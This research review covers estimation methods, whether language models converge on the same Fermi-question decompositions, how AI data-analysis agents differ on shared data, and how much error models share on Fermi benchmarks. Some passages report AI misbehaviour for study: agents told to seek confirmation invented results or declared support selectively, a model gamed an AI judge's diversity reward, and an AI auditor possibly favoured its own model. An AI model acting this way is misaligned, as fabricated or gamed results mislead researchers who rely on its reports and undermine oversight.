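BEA also adjusts both GDP and GDI for inflation with the same price index, so an error in that index affects both growth rates. For the third quarter of 2025, BEA (2025) reported GDI growth of 2.4 percent and an average of 3.4 percent for the two measures, which implies that GDP grew about two points faster than GDI. A year later the two rates almost matched, at 4.3 percent for GDP and 4.4 percent for GDI, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). But BEA had just raised its GDP figure from 3.4 percent, partly because of new data on software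 prices. The match with GDI supports the figures for spending and income in current dollars, but it can't show whether the price data are right.

### Which way each method tends to err

Leaving a part out of a sum of positive amounts always lowers the total, so bottom-up estimates tend to be too low when the list of parts is likely to be incomplete. Overestimating the listed parts can outweigh the omission, as in four of Jørgensen's seven bottom-up estimates. The evidence for this tendency is strong for methane, where measurement studies have found similar gaps for more than a decade, and weak for software. The gap between GDP and GDI shows no such pattern, since its sign changes over time.

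Top-down estimates have their own typical errors. Comparison with a familiar case can pull the estimate towards that case, making it too high for a smaller project and too low for a larger one. A measured total can include things outside the target quantity, which makes the estimate too high unless the estimator subtracts enough.

If the two methods tend to err in different directions, comparing them can expose a mistake that repeating either one would miss. If the EPA recounted every well but kept the same emission factors, it would get almost the same total. The gap between the two estimates doesn't by itself show which method is wrong, but knowing which way each method tends to err helps to interpret it.

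In the coffee-shop market, for example, Route A gives $188 million with the official revenue figure of $64.0 billion. That should be too high, because the revenue category includes other snack bars. Suppose Route C's count of 400 shops comes from a map that leaves out kiosks. Its estimate of $216 million should then be too low. The true figure can't be both below $188 million and above $216 million, so there must be at least one other error. The city may spend more per resident than the country as a whole, the 2022 revenue figure may be out of date, or 250 customers a day at $6 each may be too many for an average shop.

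## Do language models all choose the textbook decomposition?

Comparing a top-down estimate with a bottom-up one can expose a mistake. But if language models all start from the textbook decomposition, the one given in teaching material, asking five models may produce five versions of the same calculation. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens on Fermi questions or in market sizing. The nearest evidence, from mathematics problems, creative writing and classrooms, is mixed.

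### What a direct answer would require

A researcher would ask several models and a group of people the same questions, many times each, without suggesting a method. Coders would then sort the answers by the decomposition used in the written steps that accompany them. They could compare how concentrated the choices are within each model, across models and among people.

One measure of concentration is the chance that two random solvers use the same decomposition, which is the sum of the squared shares. Suppose 40 percent of people answer the coffee-shop question with Route A, 30 percent with Route B, 20 percent with Route C and 10 percent with a fourth route. The chance that two of them use the same route is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If a model takes Route B in 90 percent of its answers and Route A in the rest, the chance that two of its answers match is 0.82. Dividing 1 by each chance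 gives the effective number of options, the measure Balaji and colleagues used for forks, which is 3.3 decompositions for the people and 1.2 for the model.

Entropy is an alternative that gives more weight to rare choices:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of one decomposition. Raising e to the power H also gives an effective number, here 3.6 for the people and 1.4 for the model.

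A model can use the same route in most of its answers and still rarely match another model. If a second model takes Route C in 90 percent of its answers and Route A in the rest, its answers are as concentrated as the first model's. But two answers, one from each model, match only when both use Route A, which happens 1 percent of the time.

A comparison of models with people has to use the same questions for both, because almost everyone chooses the same decomposition on some questions. On the blades of grass problem, 83 percent of Segura and Ferrando's experts chose density, so two experts picked at random would agree at least 69 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent on the porch problem. Coders would also have to check whether the most common choice is the one in the textbooks.

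Reasoning traces can mislead too. Fortuna and Bertalanič told their models to give the final number before the reasoning, and switched off the models' thinking modes. An explanation written after the answer may justify a number that the model reached in some other way.

Their collection of 2.51 million answers to Fermi questions is the largest, but they analysed the errors in the numbers, not the choice of formula. In *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025) gave 556 realFP questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, and also scored only the final answers.

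### Trainee teachers with ChatGPT

The closest direct observation is a remark in a classroom study, *Impacto del entorno de resolución de problemas de Fermi en la complejidad* ("Impact of the setting for solving Fermi problems on complexity", 2025). Before their experiment, Gallart, Segura and Albarracín gave ChatGPT the four Valencia problems about people, tiles, grass and cars. It used only the base unit and density, never the grid, and it used the base unit more often.

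They then randomly assigned 137 trainee teachers to solve the problems at the real location, in a classroom with ChatGPT, or in a classroom without help. The table's fifth column is calculated from their counts. Flexibility ranges from 0 (never switched strategy) to 2 (switched on at least two problems).

| Setting | Grid | Base unit | Density | Chance that two solutions match | Average flexibility |
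|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the location | 39% | 10% | 51% | 42% | 1.34 |
| Classroom with ChatGPT | 23% | 48% | 29% | 37% | 1.15 |
| Classroom without help | 19% | 50% | 31% | 38% | 0.75 |

As a group, the trainees who used ChatGPT were about as varied in their strategies as those who worked without help, and individually they switched strategies more often. They also used the grid in 23 percent of their complete solutions, so they evidently didn't just copy what ChatGPT tended to do. But the percentages pool all four problems, so the trainees could still have agreed strongly on any one of them. They used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, a model that is now very old.

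The three strategies can be rearrangements of the same numbers, so realistic adjustments, such as subtracting the space taken up by trees, may matter more for accuracy than the choice of strategy. Anyone who forgets the trees will overestimate the amount of grass with all three strategies. In the study, about 40 percent of solutions at the location included a realistic adjustment. Only 11 percent did with ChatGPT and 6 percent without help, although the problem sheets included photographs of the obstacles.

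In a follow-up study in *Modelling with AI*, Gallart, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) examined how 133 trainees used ChatGPT, rather than how varied their strategies were. They identified three profiles of use, which they called expert, assistant and support. Trainees gave ChatGPT more of the work on more complex problems, while those who had already solved Fermi problems outdoors or with ChatGPT worked more independently. If people generally rely on a model most when a question is hard, its usual approach will have the most influence on questions where they have the fewest ideas of their own.

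### Mathematics problems with several solutions

A mathematics problem, like a Fermi question, can have several valid solutions, but they all give the same number. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 80 American competition problems and sorted the solutions people had posted on the website Art of Problem Solving into 217 strategies.

One problem is to count the towers of eight cubes that a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One strategy is to split the towers into three cases by the colour of the unused cube, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. Another is to count the arrangements of all nine cubes, which gives 9! ÷ (2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260. This works because each tower of eight corresponds to exactly one arrangement of nine, with the leftover cube placed on top.

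Each of the four models tested solved at least 95 percent of the problems when asked for one solution. Yang and colleagues then asked the models for multiple distinct strategies. Two AI coders classified the results, and people settled the coders' disagreements.

| Source | Valid strategies | Of the 217 human strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 128 |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 130 |
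| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 100 |
| All four models together | 225 | 175 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models have less strategic flexibility than the human reference set. But that set combines the work of many people, and each model answered each problem only once, so the study doesn't show that a typical person would list more strategies than a model. Together, the four models found 175 of the human strategies and 50 others, slightly more than the human total.

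The four models largely found the same human strategies. When at least one model found a strategy, an average of 2.9 did. If the models had missed strategies independently, all four would have missed about 6 of the 217, but all four missed the same 42. Some of those may be obscure strategies that most people would miss too.

On a subset of 20 problems, a second run increased the number of strategies found by 16 percent, and a third by another 6 percent. After three runs, the best model had found 39 of the 55 human strategies for those problems.

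### Listing strategies and using them

A model that can list five strategies may still use the same one whenever it needs only one. Yang and colleagues counted strategies only when they had asked for several, as did Sevinc and Schorcht, who had GPT-4o list methods for Fermi problems. To find out which strategies models use by default, researchers have to compare many solutions produced without such a request.

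In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. They chose problems that another small model could solve by at least three approaches. GPT-5.2 then grouped the correct solutions by approach. In a test, its judgements matched human labels for 85 percent of pairs, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 80 percent.

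Sixteen correct solutions from the 3B model covered 2.3 approaches on average, and sixteen from the 7B model covered 2.0. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, both averages fell to about 1.8. Accuracy on a separate olympiad test rose from 15 to 28 percent for the 3B model and from 19 to 37 percent for the 7B model. Only correct solutions counted, so an approach that a model tried but often got wrong would rarely appear.

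Measuring variety by wording would have led to a different conclusion. When Lee and colleagues used a training method that also rewarded varied text, the solutions looked more varied, but about 81 percent of the increase came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach. Rewarding the number of approaches directly didn't work either. The 3B model learned to write solutions that the AI judge in training counted as different, but GPT-5.2 identified only 1.4 to 1.5 approaches.

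The number of approaches also depends on what counts as different. Yang and colleagues ignored differences in algebraic manipulation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) includes a judging prompt that treats two solutions with the same general approach as different if they differ in crucial intermediate steps. By that rule, splitting the $6 coffee purchase into items and price per item could count as a new strategy.

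### Metaphors for time

The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models and reported two main groups of responses, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 responses and the weaver in 13.6 percent. The original researchers also shared 2,150 responses from 43 models with them. The river appeared in 90.2 percent of those and weaving in 3.3 percent.

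This corrects the description of two groups but leaves strong evidence that models make the same choice. It also illustrates the difference between listing metaphors and choosing one. Across all responses, including some that listed several, the effective number of metaphors, calculated from the entropy, was 6.2. Among the 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor, it was 1.9, and 85 percent of them used the river.

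Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, which made it an unusually favourable example. They also criticise the original study's broader measure, which counts two responses as similar if their score for closeness in meaning exceeds 0.8. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs of responses that gave different ideas for the same prompt still scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains after this correction.

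Neither study compared the models with people, who may also think of rivers first. Similar answers on one kind of task also don't imply similar answers on another, and AI agents that analyse data can make quite different choices.

### Why models might choose alike

Models learn from much of the same text, which includes many worked examples of the piano-tuner problem and of market sizing. This could explain why four companies' models found mostly the same human strategies, especially since the competition solutions are public. It could also explain why the Qwen models already favoured a few approaches before reinforcement learning. But none of these studies varied the training text, so they can't show how much of the pattern comes from that text and how much from some approaches being easier.

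The evidence on later training is stronger because researchers can compare a model before and after it. Lee and colleagues' experiment shows that rewarding correct answers can narrow the range of approaches a model takes. The evidence on preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of response that raters prefer, concerns answers rather than approaches. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of the Tulu 3 model on questions with two options. Preference training raised the correlation between the errors of repeated runs from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion one.

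That result shows a model becoming more consistent with itself, which doesn't necessarily make it more like other models. In a separate test of four model families, the average correlation was 0.68 within a model and 0.40 between models. Some of the repetition depends on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words. When Begin and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.85 to 0.54 with little change in accuracy.

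Prompts can also suggest a decomposition. Fortuna and Bertalanič use two prompts. In one, they ask only for step-by-step reasoning. In the other, they tell the model to break the quantity into factors and give "population x rate x fraction" as an example, which is close to Route B for the coffee-shop question. If the example made a model settle on one formula, its answers to a question might vary less.

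Six models ran with both prompts, and on average they showed no such effect. The middle half of a team's five answers typically spanned 0.25 orders of magnitude with the first prompt and 0.26 with the second. Some models changed much more than the average, with the spread falling from 0.30 to 0.01 for Phi-4 and rising from 0.33 to 0.69 for SmolLM3. This is a weak test because the prompts differed in other ways, and because answers from one formula can vary widely if the guesses that go into it do.

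### The usual formula may be a good one

Models may also choose the same decomposition because it is sensible. A city's population is easy to know, but its number of coffee shops usually isn't, so starting with the population follows the earlier advice to prefer factors one knows well. The Valencia trainees seem to have adapted to what they knew. Those who could see the location used the base unit in 10 percent of their solutions, compared with 50 percent for those who had to picture it. Models that have learned similar facts could reasonably make similar choices, even without having seen a worked example.

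Adding information to a question could show whether a model chooses its decomposition by habit or by good judgement. If the question gives the number of shops and the average number of customers per day, a model that bases its choice on the available information should switch to Route C, while one that follows a habit would still start with the population. None of the studies described here tested this.

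When models share a decomposition, their estimates are less independent, even if the decomposition is sensible. Five models that take Route B all use a guess about how often people visit a coffee shop, and none of them produces the Route C estimate that could reveal a bad guess.

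## How far do AI agents differ when they analyse the same data?

AI agents' choices are easier to count in data analysis than in Fermi estimates because they appear in the agents' code, and several teams have counted them. Agents given the same data and the same neutral instructions can reach opposite conclusions. Human research teams do this too, though agents don't cover the same range of methods as humans.

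Two studies of human teams are the usual baseline. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the data on football referees, red cards and skin tone described earlier. Balaji and colleagues report that the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. A ratio of 1 means players with darker skin have the same odds of a red card as other players, and 2.93 means they have almost three times the odds. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

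In 2022, Breznau and colleagues published the results of 73 teams that had tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers coded each team's analytical choices, but these choices left about 95 percent of the variance in the results unexplained.

### One estimand, four models and five personas

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a similar experiment with AI agents and three data sets. The first was the football data, and the second came from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower. The third was a long-running US election survey, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Each agent cleaned the data, chose a statistical model, wrote the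 code and decided whether the results supported the hypothesis. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand, the quantity to be estimated, for each question in advance. Otherwise, two correct analyses can appear to disagree. Suppose players with darker skin get a red card in 4 of 1,000 games and other players in 3 of 1,000. One analyst could report a difference of 0.1 percentage points and another an odds ratio of 1.33. The researchers asked every agent for the difference in probability, so the estimates were directly comparable.

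The agents' results varied widely even though they analysed the same data. For the television question, estimates that had passed an audit ranged from negative to positive. The agents differed in how many covariates they included, which regression method they used, how they calculated standard errors and whether they pooled election years. For the football data, some used linear models and others used logistic models.

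Bertran and colleagues also varied the persona, the attitude the prompt told the agent to adopt. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and excluded runs with serious faults, such as invented results or the wrong estimand. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

| Persona | Instruction to the agent | Runs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Suspect that the hypothesis is false | 21% |
| Standard | None beyond a rigorous analysis | 23% |
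| Positive | Assume that the hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, as the overriding goal and by any means | 57% |

The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose from the negative persona to the strong confirmation-seeking one on all three data sets. The gap was 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 for the programming trial. The prompts for the last two personas included instructions to look for support, so the gap mainly reflects how far agents follow such instructions. Results differed modestly between the negative and positive personas, whose prompts only stated an expectation. Excluding the faulty runs narrowed the gap between personas but didn't close it.

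Even with the same persona, the four models also often differed substantially in how frequently they found support in the football and programming data, but much less in the election survey. The auditor excluded 18 percent of Sonnet's runs and 48 percent of Qwen3 Coder's.

### Repeating a neutral prompt

Agents can disagree even without personas. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on records of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to combine twelve yearly files, identify people who had been reappointed, and estimate how a department's reappointment rate varied with its number of appointments. Each model did ten runs for every combination of two task presentations and four temperature settings, for a total of 480 runs.

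The instructions specified the regression, so most of the differences came from how the models prepared the data. For example, the models sorted tied records differently, which changed the appointment counted as a person's first. Only some models kept records with no department name. These choices produced distinct clusters of estimates, with slopes that varied in size and sign. Even at a temperature of zero, repeated runs did not always match.

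Most runs still agreed with the human analyst that there was no statistically significant relationship, but a few would have led to a different conclusion. The models had to write their code without seeing intermediate results, so agents that can inspect and correct their work might behave differently.

Gao and Xiao (2026) gave agents much more freedom in *When AI Analysts Disagree*. They asked 150 Claude agents, without personas, to test six hypotheses about trading in a large US stock fund between 2015 and 2024. The agents had to choose their own measures, so the estimand was open. The task followed an earlier study of 164 human teams.

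Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found growth of 6.1 percent a year, while agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6 percent. Both can be right because the fund's price rose over the period, so the value of trading could grow while the number of shares traded fell. Much of this disagreement would have disappeared if the question had specified dollar or share volume.

Other disagreements were more technical. Many agents judged whether the market had become more efficient by measuring how strongly one price change predicted the next. Agents that ignored the direction of this relationship found a typical trend of +1.6 percent a year, while those that took it into account found −0.6 percent.

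Much of the variation was between models. On market efficiency, 87 percent of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one type of measure, while every agent running Opus 4.6 chose another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the test with OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 of 35 measured volume by counting shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The middle half of the volume estimates spanned only 1.7 percentage points for Codex and 10.7 for Claude. Someone who ran only Codex would have seen close agreement and might not have noticed that the question was ambiguous.

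### The width and the location of the range

A group of agents can vary as much as a group of people and still miss methods that people use. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's Claude agents fitted a straight-line trend to the data. None worked with relative changes, although 58 percent of the human teams did. The instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have encouraged the agents to fit trends, so this result doesn't clearly show that agents tend to overlook other methods.

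Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They gave the immigration question to Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and to Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent completed 20 runs with a neutral prompt. The researchers compared the agents' analyses with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams on 174 yes-or-no features of method. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of features that two analyses share by the number that at least one of them has.

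| Analyses compared | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Human with human | about 0.45 |
| Claude Code with Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| Codex with Codex | 0.70 |
| Human with Claude Code | 0.38 |
| Human with Codex | 0.45 |
| Claude Code with Codex | 0.55 |

Claude Code's analyses varied about as much as the human ones but resembled them less than the human ones resembled each other, so they covered a partly different range. Codex's analyses resembled the human ones as much as those resembled each other, but they were also very alike, which suggests that they covered only a small part of the human range. Codex matched the human analysts in the number of analyses it ran per attempt but not in how different those analyses were, although Alizadeh and colleagues describe it as matching human diversity.

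A quarter of the human teams included Eastern European countries, compared with 10 percent of Claude Code's runs and 5 percent of Codex's. But Claude Code's main analysis usually included both the share of immigrants in a country and the rate of new arrivals, which none of the 342 human analyses did. Claude Code also planned checks that no human team had named, such as repeating the analysis with each country left out in turn.

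These different methods mostly led to similar answers. For most outcomes, the agents' estimates had roughly the same distribution as the human estimates. Two of Claude Code's 20 runs and three of Codex's concluded that the evidence supported the hypothesis, as did 8 of 72 human teams.

### Do particular choices predict particular results?

In Gao and Xiao's experiment, a single analytical choice could explain nearly all the variation in the answers to a question. The table gives the interquartile range of the estimates, in percentage points per year.

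| Quantity | Most influential choice | Variance explained | Width, all agents | Width, agents making the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | Dollars or shares | 95% | 10.69 | 0.11–0.25 |
| Quoted spread | Logarithms or levels | 88% | 0.43 | 0.003–0.11 |
| Price impact | Type of measure | 62% | 10.34 | 1.35–2.59 |
| Volatility | Logarithms or levels | 21% | 0.54 | 0.005–0.12 |
| Market efficiency | Absolute or signed values | 17% | 2.43 | 1.45–2.73 |
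| Realised spread | How to weight trades | 14% | 5.28 | 1.26–3.26 |

The last column for price impact leaves out six agents that used an unusual measure. The explained variance can be misleading. For volatility, most agents that made the same choice got almost identical results, but a few extreme estimates can dominate the variance. For market efficiency, no single choice explained much of the variance.

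For the immigration data, Alizadeh and colleagues used 15 influential choices to predict the estimates within each run. The choices explained 22 percent of the variance for Codex, 2 percent for human teams and about 1 percent for Claude Code. Some of the remaining variation may come from combinations of choices, or from details that the 15 categories don't capture.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, obtained much better predictions from the same survey with a method that allows for combinations. Their agents produced 4,392 analyses that passed an AI review, and 71 percent of these had a negative estimate. A classifier predicted the sign from a description of each analysis with an AUC of 0.92. Given one positive and one negative analysis chosen at random, it would rate the positive one as more likely to be positive 92 percent of the time, compared with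 50 percent for guessing.

The measure of immigration was especially important. Analyses that used the share of immigrants in a country tended to give negative results, while those that used migration flows tended to give positive ones. The figure of 0.92 is probably somewhat too high. The analyses came from 60 runs of up to 100 each, and the researchers split them into training and test sets without keeping each run's analyses together. The classifier may therefore have been tested on near-copies of analyses it was trained on.

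Specifying the choices can remove much of the variation. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result.

### Separating choices from chance

Even a single fixed analysis has an uncertain result, because another sample would have given somewhat different data. Miao and colleagues separate this from the uncertainty that comes from the choice of analysis:

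total variance = average sampling variance within an analysis + variance between analyses

Suppose that, in the loyalty-app example, sampling error has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and the expected results of different analyses have a standard deviation of 4 points. The total variance is 9 + 16 = 25, so the overall standard deviation is 5 points. Collecting more data would reduce the sampling error but not the variation between analyses.

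For the immigration question, the middle 95 percent of the agents' estimates spanned 0.040, while a single analysis's confidence interval spanned 0.014 on average. If both distributions were roughly normal, the choice of analysis would account for about 90 percent of the total variance.

That share partly reflects the design. Miao and colleagues told their agents to run ten analyses in each of ten rounds and to vary seven kinds of choice, including the outcome and the measure of immigration. They also gave two-thirds of the agents opposing political views. Agents with a neutral prompt and no instruction to explore might vary less. Some of the variation between analyses is also sampling error, because the researchers had only one data set. Two analyses that use different countries would give somewhat different results even if both had the same expected value.

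The agents' analyses varied widely but still didn't cover the full range of human ones. About 80 percent of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents had also used, but these types are broad, and analyses of the same type can differ in their other choices. About 13.5 percent of the human test statistics fell outside the agents' central 95 percent, compared with the 5 percent expected if the two distributions were the same. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign that people report their results selectively, but it could also mean that the agents missed some legitimate analyses that give extreme results.

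### Stated beliefs and instructions to find support

Evidence is mixed on whether a stated belief changes an agent's results. Miao and colleagues told some agents that they favoured immigration and others that they opposed it, without asking for any particular result. Each agent chose one analysis to report after the tenth round. The two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human teams with opposing views. A gap of 0.008 appeared even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real relationship.

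Alizadeh and colleagues found no such shift. When they told agents to believe that immigration reduces support for social policy, the average estimate of both agents moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Several differences in design could explain this. Miao and colleagues reminded their agents of their views in every round and compared the single result that each agent chose to report. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief once, compared it with a neutral prompt and averaged all the analyses in a run. They also used newer models. In Miao and colleagues' first round, the opposing agents had nearly identical results, so the bias may develop only through repeated searching and selection.

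An explicit request for support had a much larger effect on one agent. Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The number of Claude Code runs that declared support rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, but the estimates hardly changed, so comparing only the estimates would have missed the shift. Claude Code also stated in advance less often what would count as support. For Codex, the number of runs that declared support rose only from 3 to 5. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, confirmation-seeking agents also reported lower p-values in the football and programming data, so more than their conclusions had changed.

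### Agreement after reading other reports

Gao and Xiao also tested whether feedback would make their agents' estimates converge. After reading reviews by other AI agents, 42 percent of the agents changed their measures, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. The agents then read the five highest-rated reports. Where agents using the same type of measure converged, the spread of their estimates fell by 80 to 99 percent.

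On trading volume, 87 percent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were mostly imitating the reports. Their convergence therefore doesn't show that they had found the best method, and agreement between agents that have read each other's work is weaker evidence than agreement between agents that worked separately.

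### Can an AI auditor judge what is defensible?

All of this depends on which analyses count as reasonable. An AI auditor trained on similar material may accept the same questionable methods as the agents and reject a good method that neither would normally use. This is a particular concern in Bertran and colleagues' study, where the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models audited. It excluded only 5 percent of Sonnet's runs with the standard persona, compared with 19 to 29 percent for the other models. Sonnet may have done better work, and the auditor did reject 41 and 48 percent of Sonnet's runs with the two confirmation-seeking personas, but favouritism can't be ruled out from these figures.

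Bertran and colleagues accept much of the objection. They argue that people cannot comprehensively review so many analyses, but acknowledge that the result depends on the chosen standards and that how to evaluate AI auditors is still an open question. They also say they don't know how far the agents' range overlaps with the human one, and that models may share blind spots from their training data.

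Miao and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They had an OpenAI model review analyses by Claude, then asked people with PhD-level statistical training to judge 40 of them, with three reviewers for each. For 78 percent of the 40, at least two of the three reviewers passed the analysis, so most of the agents' work looked acceptable to experts too.

The AI reviewer and the human majority agreed on 70 percent of the 40 analyses. Because both passed most of the analyses, they would have agreed on roughly 60 to 70 percent even if they had passed the same shares at random. The human experts also disagreed with each other a good deal, so their verdicts aren't a firm standard for judging the AI reviewer. Their average agreement was 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also saw only summaries of the methods, so they couldn't have caught mistakes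 in the code.

In a later part of their study, Gao and Xiao used AI agents to list and rate alternative analyses for ten published papers. For three papers, the AI validator rated the paper's own main choice as invalid, so AI standards can be stricter than those of human authors and referees. A second system, built on an OpenAI model, agreed with the original Claude-based system on 221 of the 334 options that the researchers could match between the two. The systems reached the same overall conclusion about six of the ten papers.

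## How much error do language models share on Fermi questions?

On Fermi questions, the language models that researchers have tested mostly make similar errors. A model makes nearly the same error each time it answers a given question, and different models share much of that error. AI agents that analyse the same data, by contrast, can reach opposite results.

### Three sets of questions

The evidence comes from three test sets. The first is realFP, which Kalyan and colleagues collected from websites, quizzes and olympiads. They set aside 558 questions for testing. Expert annotators wrote the reference solutions, most of which have about two sub-questions, but 176 have longer chains, with up to ten. Kalyan and colleagues list having only one solution per question as a limitation and suggest collecting alternatives.

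The second set comes from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. Its answer key gives each answer only as an exponent of ten, such as 13 for the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania. An estimate of 8 × 10¹³ therefore has a log error of +0.9 even if it is exactly right.

Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, made the third set by hand. They filled five containers with marbles, M&Ms or quarters, counted three times and took the median. For example, a measuring cup holds 62 marbles and a Starbucks iced-drink cup 382 M&Ms. These answers are reliable, but there are only 15 of them, all between 13 and 382.

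### Scores since 2021

Kalyan and colleagues score an answer by its distance from the reference:

score = max(0, 1 − |log error| ÷ 3)

An exact answer scores 1, and an answer that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more scores 0.

| Method | Year of test | Average score on realFP |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on Fermi questions | 2021 | 0.21 |
| Answering 1,000 to every question | 2021 | 0.22 |
| Small network trained to predict the number | 2021 | 0.32 |
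| GPT-3.5 | 2025 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2025 | 0.44–0.47 |
| GPT-4 | 2025 | 0.47–0.50 |
| Unnamed frontier model | 2026 | 0.61 |

The 2025 scores are from Liu and colleagues, who used three prompts with different amounts of detail. They had GPT-3.5 sort the questions into "standard" ones, which are clear and concise, and "specific" ones, which are vague or depend on obscure facts. With the most detailed prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 on the standard questions and 0.35 on the specific ones. The lower score may mean that unclear questions cause error, but GPT-3.5 may also have labelled questions "specific" because it knew little about them.

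The newest score is from Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026), a results page from a project that is building its own Fermi benchmark. The median score was 0.74, or an error of about a factor of 6. The number of steps in the reference solution made almost no difference to scores, but the size of the answer mattered more. The average was 0.67 for answers between 1 and 1,000, 0.53 above a billion and 0.39 below 1. Sentinel warns that some reference answers are wrong, so even a perfect estimator wouldn't score 1.

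### Thirty answers from one model

An average score can't show how much error repeated answers share. To measure that, Fortuna and Bertalanič gave 529 realFP questions to 15 open-weight models and collected 2.51 million answers, about 350 per question from most of the models. The models had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, small by current standards, and ran with their thinking modes switched off. Depending on the model, 12 to 34 percent of answers were correct to the order of magnitude, and 30 to 63 percent were wrong by more than a factor of 100.

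The median intraclass correlation was 0.906, so about nine-tenths of the error variance was between questions and a tenth was between repeated answers to the same question. Thirty answers were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number of estimates.

Fortuna and Bertalanič then formed teams, each made up of copies of one model, and combined each team's answers using the geometric mean. They measured the average absolute log error, capping each miss at five orders of magnitude. Teams of thirty reduced this error by a median of 1.7 percent compared with a single answer. They also simulated answers by keeping the size of each error but choosing its direction at random, which made the answers to each question unbiased. Combining thirty simulated answers reduced the error by 74 to 79 percent.

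The copies did not influence each other, and their answers to each question scattered independently around the wrong value. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the average error for the question and the run, the correlation between teammates' remaining errors was between −0.01 and 0.03.

A second round of data collection with a single pair of prompts gave almost the same results on realFP and extended the test to the other two sets.

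| | realFP | Science Olympiad | Containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 529 | 500 | 15 |
| Median intraclass correlation | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Error reduction with 30 answers, median model | 1.7% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Error reduction with 30 answers, best case | 5.4% | 5.7% | 21.7% |

### Errors that different models share

Asking different models helps more, but they also tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. The errors in single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty answers from thirty such models would be worth about 1.65 independent ones. Assuming the models are equally accurate, roughly 59 percent of the error variance is common to all of them, 32 percent is specific to one model but recurs whenever it answers the question, and 9 percent is specific to a single answer.

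Averaging each model's answers to a question removed most of the scatter and raised the correlation between models' errors to 0.83. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflate this figure, as does the models' shared tendency to answer towards the middle of the scale. For example, two models that answered a million to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any specific misconception. After removing this tendency and using methods that limit the influence of extreme questions, the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.69.

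Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families (0.833 against 0.825 before these corrections), so choosing models from different developers wouldn't have made the errors much more independent.

### The pull towards a million

All 15 models showed the pull towards roughly a million described earlier. The typical model overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated those above it. For each order of magnitude between the true value and a model's own crossover point, where its overestimates turned into underestimates, its error grew by 0.21 to 0.48 orders of magnitude, depending on the model. A model with a crossover point of two million would therefore underestimate a quantity of two billion by a factor of between 4 and 28.

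This pattern explains a median of only 17 percent of the item-level variance, and most of the shared error is specific to individual questions.

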